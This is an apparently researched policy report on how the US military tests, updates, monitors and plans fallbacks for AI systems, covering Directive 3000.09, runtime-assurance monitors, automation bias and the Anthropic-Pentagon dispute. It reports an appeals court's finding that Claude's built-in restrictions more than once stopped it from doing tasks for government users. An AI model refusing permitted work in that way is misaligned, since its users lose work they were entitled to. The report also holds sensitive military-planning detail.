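The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires two senior reviews for American autonomous weapons, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

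A modified weapon has to go through both reviews again if changes, for instance to its algorithms or targets, take it substantially outside the earlier approval. The directive does not define "substantially" or set a numerical threshold, such as a drop in accuracy, that would trigger a review. Whether a change requires review therefore depends largely on how narrowly the first approval described the weapon. The modified weapon is compared with the approved weapon rather than the previous version, so a series of small updates could eventually require a review.

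The table applies the rule to some invented cases.

| Change | New senior review? |
|---|---|
| Retraining an approved autonomous weapon on more pictures of the same targets in the same region | Probably not |
| Adding a new kind of target that the approval did not cover | Probably |
| Letting a weapon choose targets that an operator used to choose | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| Retraining a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected | No |
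| Retraining a mine detector on an unarmed underwater vehicle | No, the directive doesn't apply |

The exemptions are broad. They cover weapons whose operators select every target, and some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. They also cover non-lethal systems that act against equipment without physical force, which could include some jammers. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

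Exempt weapons still need testing. After the first operational tests, the Department of Defense requires tests of any further change to ensure that "critical safety features" have not degraded. The Pentagon's operational testing office directs these tests. Testers must look for new "operating states", meaning changes in the system's status, such as a move from searching to tracking. A new state calls for extra tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may mean repeating operational tests of the whole system.

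That approach works better for conventional software than for a retrained model. The drone that now mislabels ambulances still searches, tracks and attacks in the same order. A team that checked only those states could conclude that little had changed, even though the drone might now attack different vehicles.

The directive requires officials to verify, before a weapon is fielded, that tests have shown it can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A long wait for approval could keep a known fault in service.

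### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

NSPM-11, the memorandum of 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The White House also ordered a yearly review of the directive so that the rules keep pace with AI. No public version of the update had appeared by early December, though the department may have finished it without releasing it. Any changes are therefore not publicly known, and the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

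Liang reported that a January order to accept AI models for "any lawful use" implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The June memorandum calls for a directive that ensures "deliberate adoption" and respects the chain of command, but the memorandum is also meant to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. These goals could lead to lighter review of updates or only to clearer definitions.

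Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops. In a June letter, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents involving systems that only recommend targets. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, which could lead a host country to restrict American access to its bases or airspace.

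Others disagree about which systems the directive should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, a major update to targeting software might need senior approval even if no drone or missile had changed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, preferred to tighten the existing definitions. The wider definition would close a gap, but it could also send many routine software updates to three of the department's busiest officials, unless the revised directive also specified which updates were too small to need their approval.

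According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* is titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09" and adds provisions on legal reviews to the previous year's act.

### What Instruction 8430.01 requires

A newer rule, the Department of War's Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September. It applies to nearly all of the department's software, including software unrelated to weapons, but not to early research and prototypes.

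The instruction's main idea is that tests, security scans and deployment should be "continuous activities, not final gates". It tells teams to automate them as far as practical so that developers and users get results with every code change. Operational testers must accept evidence from validated automated tests if those tests are realistic enough. Teams must also test software against resilience requirements, including ways to return to an earlier version.

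For each AI capability, the responsible organisation must:

- work out the risks of that particular use;
- set measurable performance benchmarks;
- verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory; and
- keep monitoring the benchmarks while the capability is in operation.

The instruction also covers AI tools that help write software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) highlights the rule that developers remain fully accountable for code written by an AI tool. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. Because an AI tool can write a patch in minutes, human review may become the slowest part of releasing an update.

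These rules would catch many ordinary regressions but could miss the ambulance error, because a benchmark can be a single overall score and the AI section doesn't specifically require results by category. The rules do require teams to detect "unintended bias", which a careful team might read as covering a model that does worse on ambulances. The phrase "every code change" is also slightly too narrow, because developers can retrain a model and alter all its answers without changing any code. Programmes should write their own rule that new parameters count as a change.

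### How fast updates are in practice

In the US Navy's Project AMMO, better tools reportedly cut the time needed to teach underwater drones to recognise a new mine from months to days, and the Navy followed this with its Domino contract. But once retraining is faster, the other steps account for most of the delay. Suppose that collecting and labelling sonar images takes six weeks, testing takes three and delivery to the ships takes one. Cutting retraining from 26 weeks to one would shorten the whole cycle from 36 weeks to 11. Cutting it again, from a week to a day, would save less than another week. Delivery matters too, as the late arrival of the Patriot correction at Dhahran showed.

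Ukraine has had to work faster because Russian jamming and camouflage keep changing. Ukrainian drone makers alter radio links and guidance software in response, and Russian units then look for ways to counter the new version. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that the success rate of the Excalibur, an American guided shell, had fallen from 70% to 6% in six weeks as Russia adapted its jamming. The shell depends on GPS and is not an AI system, so its decline suggests how quickly an enemy can adapt but does not predict how image models would perform.

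To see what that pace would mean for an army that updates its software, suppose the enemy takes six weeks to defeat each version, and the software is useless from then until the next update arrives. If an update takes d days, the software works for 42 / (42 + d) of the time.

| Days to release an update | Share of the time the software works |
|---|---|
| 182 | 19% |
| 14 | 75% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 4 | 91% |
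| 3 | 93% |

Shortening the cycle from six months to two weeks makes a very large difference. Adding a fourth day to a three-day cycle loses only two percentage points. Spending that day on automated regression tests would be worthwhile if the tests stopped a useless version at least once in about every 46 updates, assuming the army would otherwise have kept using that version for the full six weeks. An extra week of trials loses 12 points, which is harder to justify during a war unless the system's errors can do serious harm.

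### The 30-day rule and the waiver board

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War argues that its forces cannot work with frontier models that are "months or years old". It told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries from suppliers so that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models.

The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Its list of possible "blockers" includes testing and certification. The board can't waive Congress's rules on operational testing, but many of the detailed rules, including Manual 5000.101 and Instruction 8430.01, are department policy. Directive 3000.09 has its own waiver procedure, and the strategy doesn't explain how that procedure relates to the board's. It also doesn't require the board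 to publish its waivers.

The argument for moving quickly is that military AI is a race, and that delay also puts troops at risk because they go without a tool that might have protected them. The strategy concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but it doesn't estimate either risk. It orders measurements of how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and decisions on future funding are to be based mainly on these. An error rate could count as part of the effect on missions, but nobody has to report one.

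Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers were "long overdue for removal", but object that the department has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. Frontier models do many tasks and change constantly, so one test before fielding is no longer enough. If nobody has mapped a model's failures, some operators will trust it too much because it writes fluently. Others will distrust it and work around it, which defeats the purpose of adopting it quickly.

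The workload has also grown. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May the department raised the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each of the eight released a major model every four months, a new one would arrive about every 15 days, and evaluators with 30 days for each would be working on about two at any time. Kane and Chaudhry add that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's priority projects, which suggests that some causes of delay remained after rules were removed.

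Some of their evidence is weaker. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, but it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. They also attribute a one-month deployment mandate to the June memorandum, whose published text contains no such deadline. The January strategy does require the ability to deploy models within 30 days, but it does not order every new model into use. The difference may be small in practice, since suppliers and officials know that the department is measuring speed.

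The June memorandum does more for testing than their criticism implies. It ordered the Secretary of War, acting through the Director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard test methods within 120 days, including methods for maintaining high-security AI systems. It also called for a national security test range, if money is available. But standard methods don't help much without people to apply them, and the memorandum provided no new money.

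Releasing an update quickly is much easier to justify in some cases than in others. When an enemy has defeated a target-recognition model, the old version is nearly useless, so even a poorly tested replacement may be worth trying. A language model that summarises reports, however, still works after its maker releases a better one. Waiting another month to update it means forgoing an improvement that will often be modest, whereas the new model may fail in ways its users have never seen.

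### Ways to move quickly and still test

Automated retesting is the easiest compromise, and Instruction 8430.01 already encourages it. A programme can keep several thousand test questions or pictures, hide some of them from the supplier, and run them all on each new version overnight. Most of the work is in writing the tests, which a force can do in peacetime before the new model exists. But automated tests find only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for, and they can't show how a tired crew will react to a new version's mistakes.

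An army could also require different checks for different uses. It might let staff draft routine letters with a new model as soon as it passes the automated tests. A headquarters that uses the model to propose plans could run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks. Before the model helped to choose targets, the army could insist on a decision by a named official and a trial with ordinary crews that included some deliberately wrong answers. The 30-day goal would then apply fully to drafting letters but hardly at all to choosing targets.

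Waivers of test requirements could also have limits. The June memorandum lets agencies keep working with companies that repeatedly break its policies, but each exception lasts at most a year and the agency's head must report it in writing within 30 days. A test waiver could carry the same conditions and set a date for running the missing test.

When a general-purpose model is approved only for certain uses, a user can go beyond them with a single request. An officer who has a model for drafting letters can paste in a list of sites and ask which to strike first. Written rules alone probably won't prevent that during a war. Engineers can build targeting software to accept only approved versions of a model, and can set up the office portal to log or block requests about targets, but they have to add those controls before the model arrives.

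## What must be ready in case the AI fails or becomes unavailable?

A well-tested model can still fail, and a force can lose access to a working one because of a cut cable or a cancelled contract. The force needs a fallback for each kind of loss, and staff have to buy and practise the fallbacks before a war.

### When the model gives wrong outputs

Under runtime assurance, a monitor hands control to a simpler, more thoroughly tested controller when it detects that the AI can no longer be trusted. The Department of Defense suggests that the monitor check, for example, whether the system is in a situation that was rare in training, whether the AI's output is outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would change the answer.

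Physical limits are the easiest to monitor. Suppose an AI steers an uncrewed patrol boat at 10 metres per second towards an anchored ship, and the navy forbids the boat to come within 200 metres of other vessels. The safe controller only brakes, slowing the boat by 0.5 metres per second every second. Once a second, the monitor calculates how much room the boat would need to stop if the AI kept control until the next check.

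| Part of the calculation | Distance |
|---|---|
| One more second under the AI | 10 m |
| Two seconds to switch controllers | 20 m |
| Braking: 10² / (2 × 0.5) | 100 m |
| Possible error in the measured distance | 15 m |
| Total | 145 m |

The monitor must therefore switch if the boat is less than 345 metres from the ship. At 350 metres, it leaves the AI in control. A second later the boat is at 340 metres, so the monitor switches. The boat covers 120 metres while switching and braking, and stops 220 metres from the ship, or 205 metres if the measured distance was 15 metres too high. The monitor's decision doesn't depend on why the AI was heading for the ship, or whether it was about to turn away.

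This calculation holds only if the ship is stationary. If the ship were approaching at 5 metres per second, it would cover another 115 metres in the 23 seconds before the boat stopped, so the monitor would have to switch at 460 metres. Braking would also leave the boat in the ship's path, so turning away would be safer. Engineers also need a rule for returning control, or the boat could alternate between the two controllers every few seconds.

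Target recognition is much harder to monitor, because no simple program can tell whether the AI has correctly labeled an object a missile launcher. If one could, the army would use it instead of the AI. A monitor can still flag unfamiliar images or check a proposed target's coordinates against a list of protected sites. It can then pass doubtful cases to a person.

The army needs enough analysts to examine the cases that the monitor flags. Suppose software labels 1,000 images per shift and gets 5% wrong, and the monitor flags 80% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones. Analysts have to examine 135 images, and 10 wrong labels get through. If new enemy camouflage raises the error rate to 30%, they have to examine 310 images, and 60 wrong labels get through. An army that had staffed the fallback for the peacetime error rate would then have too few analysts.

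When the fallback is a person, the Department of Defense tells testers to consider that person's attention, fatigue and response time. Someone who has watched a screen for six hours might need 30 seconds to understand the situation, and a patrol boat could travel 300 metres in that time. The officer on duty also needs written authority to stop using the software immediately, because restoring an earlier version of the model takes time and that version may have the same fault.

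### When the link to the servers fails

Large language models usually run in distant data centres. A unit that may lose its connection needs a model on its own computers, and it will often have to be a smaller one. The memory required is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes. A model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 800 gigabytes, which requires specialised servers. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, needs 4 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. Units near the fighting may also lack the stable electricity and cooling that larger computers need.

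The smaller model may be much worse at some tasks, as the WARBENCH results on the law of war showed. An army might let its local model summarise reports but not recommend strikes, and should test the model on exactly the tasks it allows. The local copy of any database starts to go out of date when the link fails, so the screen should show when each record was last updated. Technicians also need a way to erase the computer before the enemy can capture it.

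Armed forces already prepare for lost communications with a PACE plan, which lists primary, alternate, contingency and emergency methods in the order a unit will try them. The same approach works for AI. The table gives a hypothetical plan for a targeting cell, a small team that reviews reports of possible targets and recommends which to attack. The cell receives 60 reports an hour.

| Level | Method | When the cell switches to it | Reports it can handle per hour | Work allowed |
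|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Large model, reached by satellite | Normal use | 80 | Sorting, matching and ranking reports |
| Alternate | Another company's model, reached by ground cable | No answer for two minutes | 70 | The same |
| Contingency | Small model on the cell's own server | Both links down for five minutes | 25 | Sorting and summarising; people do the rest |
| Emergency | Paper maps, radio and a printed list of protected sites | Server or power fails | 6 | Only targets firing on friendly troops |

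At the emergency level, the backlog grows by 54 reports an hour and reaches 216 after four hours. When the satellite link returns, the cell can clear only 20 old reports an hour while keeping up with new ones, so catching up would take almost 11 hours. By then most mobile targets would have moved. The plan should specify which reports to discard and require the cell to recommend fewer strikes when it has less capacity. Otherwise, staff may try to keep up by checking each target less carefully.

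The four methods also need to fail for different reasons. If the primary and alternate links each work 95% of the time and fail independently, the cell loses both for about 22 hours a year. If both depend on a single router that is down 2% of the time, the cell loses both for at least 175 hours a year. An enemy who jams satellites and cuts cables on the same day would make the actual loss longer than either estimate.

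The plan must name the person who orders each switch and explain how the cell tells its neighbours that it has switched. If one unit changes to paper maps while another still relies on the shared digital map, the second unit may not see where the first has moved its troops.

### When the supplier withdraws or the government bans it

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, fell out over what the military could do with the model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most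 restrictions but kept those two.

The Pentagon argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. A senior official said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called for permission in real time, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It told the Pentagon that it had no objection to that operation, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

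On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, an order that the government later conceded had no basis in statute.

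The war with Iran began the next day, and US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank targets from the start, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Without the transition period, the fighting would have started just as the command lost a tool it relied on.

A memorandum of 5 March gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The time an office needs depends on how much work it has built around one model. Suppose a headquarters uses Claude for 60 tasks, and each of its two test teams needs six working days to adapt and retest one task on a new model. The move would take 36 weeks, or about 250 days. With three teams it would take 24 weeks, or 168 days, just within the limit.

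After the order, some agencies had to work out how much they depended on Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Military contractors had built Claude into some products and used it to create others. A useful peacetime inventory would record both kinds of product.

### Two courts and eight suppliers

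Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no good reason to suspect Anthropic of planning to do this. She also found that the government had illegally punished the company for publicly criticising it.

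The government did not rebut evidence showing that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government had first warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation. It later argued that the real danger was that Anthropic could secretly tamper with a future version.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The law it applied refers to "any person" rather than an adversary. The majority said that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract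 term, not for its opinions.

The different wording of the two laws may explain part of the disagreement, but not why the courts disagreed about retaliation. The evidence about refusals is also less clear than in the majority's summary. In one 2025 incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security users, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

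Earlier rulings had also conflicted, and MeriTalk reported in April that Anthropic could not have Defense Department contracts but could work with other agencies. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree. The request was still pending in late November.

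A military cannot rely on courts to settle a dispute with an AI supplier in time. The appeals court ruled 200 days after Anthropic filed its case, while the bombing campaign against Iran lasted 38 days. In April, the court refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case, partly because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

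On 1 May the Pentagon went from one cleared frontier supplier to eight. That was a sensible response, whichever side was right, because it makes the loss of any one company less serious. But a company on the list is not a ready replacement until staff have connected its model, adapted their instructions to it and tested it on their own tasks. A headquarters could send a tenth of its routine work to a second model throughout the year, so that switching would mean expanding the use of a model that already works there.

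More suppliers would not remove the concern about unpredictability, which seemed to trouble two of the appeals judges most. At the hearing in May, one of them said that even setting aside the fear of a remote "kill switch", the Pentagon would still worry that "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The same worry applies to every frontier model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models, and relied instead on its distrust of the company.

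### What the White House's supplier clause can secure

In June, while the lawsuits continued, the White House directed agencies in NSPM-11 to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or to prevent its use. Agencies must also ensure that none can make material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

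The word "capability" makes the rule much stricter than an ordinary contract. A contract can forbid a company to switch off a model, but a company that runs the model on its own servers can still switch it off. Read literally, the rule requires the government to control the computers that run the model and hold its own copy of it. The arrangement Lin described would already have met much of that standard, since Anthropic could not access its deployed models.

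It is also unclear whether government approval would allow a company to disable a system or only to change it. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, takes the view that it would allow both in his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. If approval covers only changes, even an emergency switch that a company could use only with official permission would be prohibited. Such a switch might be useful if the enemy captured a computer, so agencies should settle the point when they write contracts.

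The rule covers two of the problems in the Anthropic dispute only partly or not at all. A model that refuses a task because of its original training has not changed since delivery, so only testing is likely to reveal the refusal in advance. The rule also concerns companies and adversaries, so it offers no protection when the government itself orders the removal.

A contract can give the government a copy of the model and the right to run it for, say, two years after its relationship with the supplier ends. It can also require the supplier to give a year's notice before withdrawing, give testers access before each new version is released, and help the government move to a competitor. With its own copy, the military could keep using the model while it looked for a replacement, although the model would slowly become less useful as the world changed.

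No contract can make an unwilling or bankrupt company produce a good new version, or prove that a version contains no hidden behaviour. A court may award compensation, but probably long after the battle. Hegseth had threatened to obtain Claude without restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Even if that had worked, the Pentagon would have depended on engineers working against their employer's wishes.

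The memorandum's main penalty, having agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, could also take away the system the rule is meant to keep available. The one-year exceptions reduce this problem by giving an agency time to find a substitute. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the other half of the article, asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. The Pentagon would answer that a tool it cannot be sure of using is less useful in a war than a slightly weaker one without conditions.

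### When the crew trusts it too much or too little

The best-known example of a crew trusting a military computer too much is again the Patriot air defence system, which used conventional software. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry published in 2004 found that the computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed.

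The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poorer picture of the airspace than they should have. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. According to the inquiry, Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training focused on general threats rather than false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when the aircraft changed course.

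A day or so later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting his aircraft. On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that Patriots in Iraq had engaged only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, crews would see about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The board found that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which would leave little time to hesitate. In Iraq, crews needed practice in recognising when the computer was likely to be wrong.

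Newer experiments suggest that people still defer too easily to machines. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked volunteers to tell enemies from civilians in pictures shown briefly and decide whether to fire a missile in a simulation. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The volunteers were not soldiers and nobody was in danger, so the exact figures may not apply to a trained crew.

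Experience makes people less likely to defer to an AI's wrong suggestions, but it doesn't prevent it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
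| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced group resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced group, but still answered incorrectly more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They also had far more time than a Patriot crew has.

The opposite mistake is to ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors apparently gained little from a tool that outperformed them. A crew that switches off good software after one embarrassing mistake would also lose its benefits.

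A short course may not be enough to stop staff from trusting AI too much or too little. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. NSPM-11 ordered a training curriculum on AI's uses and limitations by early October 2026. If the curriculum gives most staff only an introduction, it could increase over-reliance.

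Training with deliberate errors looks more promising. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial plant. Those who had met faulty advice during training checked later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. A military version could include wrong labels at unpredictable times and show crews afterwards which ones they had accepted. It should include plenty of correct labels too, so that crews don't learn to reject everything.

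### Keeping manual skills

People who rarely do a task by hand tend to get worse at it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one growth of a certain type in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients could explain part of the fall.

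Some skills last longer than others. When Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less automation, their hand-flying was rusty but mostly adequate. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and noticing instrument failures. A targeting cell should therefore practise judging conflicting reports without the AI, as well as plotting positions on a paper map.

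Staff turnover makes regular practice more important. If a third of a cell leaves every year and only those who joined before the AI arrived know the manual method, about 30% of the cell will still know it after three years. New members need to learn it when they join. The army could also require everyone to pass a manual test every six months, much as pilots have to keep their qualifications current.

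Exercises without the AI give commanders figures for their plans. A cell can work through two similar scenarios, one with the software and one without, and compare its speed and mistakes. The PACE table's figure of six reports an hour would be a guess until someone measured it with ordinary staff at night.

Exercises without the AI system take time that units could spend learning to use it better, so one well-run day every few months is probably a reasonable compromise. The organisers should disconnect the system instead of asking people to pretend it is unavailable. Staff may then discover, for example, that the only up-to-date copy of the list of protected sites is on the disconnected server.

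## Who is responsible for this work, and can they do it?

Somebody has to order exercises like these, pay for new training data and stop a bad update before it reaches the troops. No single office in the US Defense Department does all of this. One office writes most of the AI policy, the armed services buy and maintain the systems, and several organisations test them.

### Who does what in the United States

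| Function | Who does it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) | It relies on others to carry the policy out |
| Developmental testing | The programme office, its contractors and government test teams | The programme office wants the system to succeed |
| Operational testing | Each armed service's own test organisation | It belongs to the service that wants the system |
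| Oversight of operational testing | The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) | It watches only the programmes on its list |
| Maintenance | The programme manager, with the service's money | Upkeep competes with new purchases |
| Accepting the remaining risk | Several officials, depending on the kind of risk | Nobody may be looking at all of it |

The CDAO has the main responsibility for AI policy, as GAO explained in October 2026, but the services and defence agencies have to carry it out and find their own staff. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons is a partial exception, because it came from the under secretary for policy and set up its own working group.

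Until August 2025 the CDAO reported to the deputy secretary of defense. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees the office that writes the guidebooks on developmental testing. The move could help the two offices work together, but it also puts AI policy and the advice on how to test AI under an official whose job is to get new technology into use.

Paying for upkeep is awkward because Congress gives the services separate sums for development, buying equipment, and operations and maintenance. Correcting a fault normally counts as maintenance and adding a capability as development, but retraining the ship software on a rival's altered frigates could count as either. If the navy has money left only in the wrong account, a cheap retraining job may have to wait for the next budget. Since fiscal year 2021, Congress has let a few software programmes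 pay for all this work from one account, which suits AI much better.

Several people accept the remaining risk. Under the department's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers rate each hazard by its severity and likelihood. The programme manager can accept low and medium risks, a more senior programme executive accepts serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official accepts high ones. Another official decides whether the software is secure enough to connect to a network. In operations, a commander accepts the risk of using the system on a particular day.

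Wrong labels don't fit this scheme well. Mistaking a merchant ship for a warship could kill civilians, so it is clearly a safety hazard. The reverse mistake looks more like poor performance, which is a matter for the operational testers, even though the navy could lose a ship because of it.

The department has tried to put more of the responsibility for uncrewed systems in one place. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single "direct reporting" manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. This should make it easier to find out who made a decision. Outside testers are still needed, because a manager who has to deliver drones is in a poor position to judge whether they are ready.

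### Why testers should be independent

A programme manager has good reasons to want a system to pass, because delay costs money and a bad result may lead Congress to cut the programme. That incentive can distort the evidence even if nobody hides anything. Suppose a system below the required standard has a 20% chance of passing a trial by luck. If the manager blames each failure on the trial and repeats it up to twice, the chance of a pass rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³). An independent tester would count the failed trials as well as the pass.

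Congress created DOT&E in 1983. By law, its director reports to the secretary of defense without needing anyone else's approval, and also to Congress. A major weapon programme normally can't enter full production until its operational tests are complete and the director has reported on them. The law also restricts what a contractor's staff may do in those tests.

A formally independent reviewer is of little use without time to read the evidence. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and the company QinetiQ was supposed to be the independent adviser. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and that QinetiQ had supported it without reading BAE's reports. An assurance case for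 an AI system could easily go wrong in the same way.

Independent review does take time, and the delay depends heavily on how busy the reviewers are. Suppose an office can review ten test plans a month and receives eight, at irregular intervals. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from receiving a plan to finishing it is

1 / (10 − 8) = 0.5 months

If staff cuts reduce the office's capacity by 15%, to 8.5 plans a month, the process takes an average of 1 / (8.5 − 8) = 2 months, four times as long as before. The office can avoid this delay by reading each plan less carefully, or programmes can look for a way to bypass the process.

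Bringing testers in early saves some of this time. They can help design the developer's trials and use the results instead of repeating every trial themselves. Above all, they should keep their own test data, withheld from the developer, and be able to publish an unwelcome conclusion. Testers who spend years with one team may become attached to its product, so it would also be sensible to have someone new review the final evidence.

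### The cuts to the operational test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to about 45. Published totals for the cut vary because some count people and others count posts, and some leave out administrative or military staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) gives the clearest breakdown, which covers authorised civilian posts.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
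|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office regained some posts after the first cut, but unevenly. Cyber assessment is almost back to its old size, while land warfare has about a quarter of the posts it had.

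The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. (Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives 173 as the number before about 90 removals, but GAO's yearly totals suggest that 173 was the number left.) Some programmes left the list because the department had cancelled or merged them, and others because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight.

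The shorter list of programmes has not fully made up for the cuts in posts. In May 2025 the four warfare areas together had 62 posts, or about one for every four programmes on the 2024 list. Immediately after the cut there were about ten programmes per post. By January 2026 there were 28 posts for 173 programmes, or about six programmes per post. These ratios are rough measures of workload, since some posts may have been empty and military staff did some of the work.

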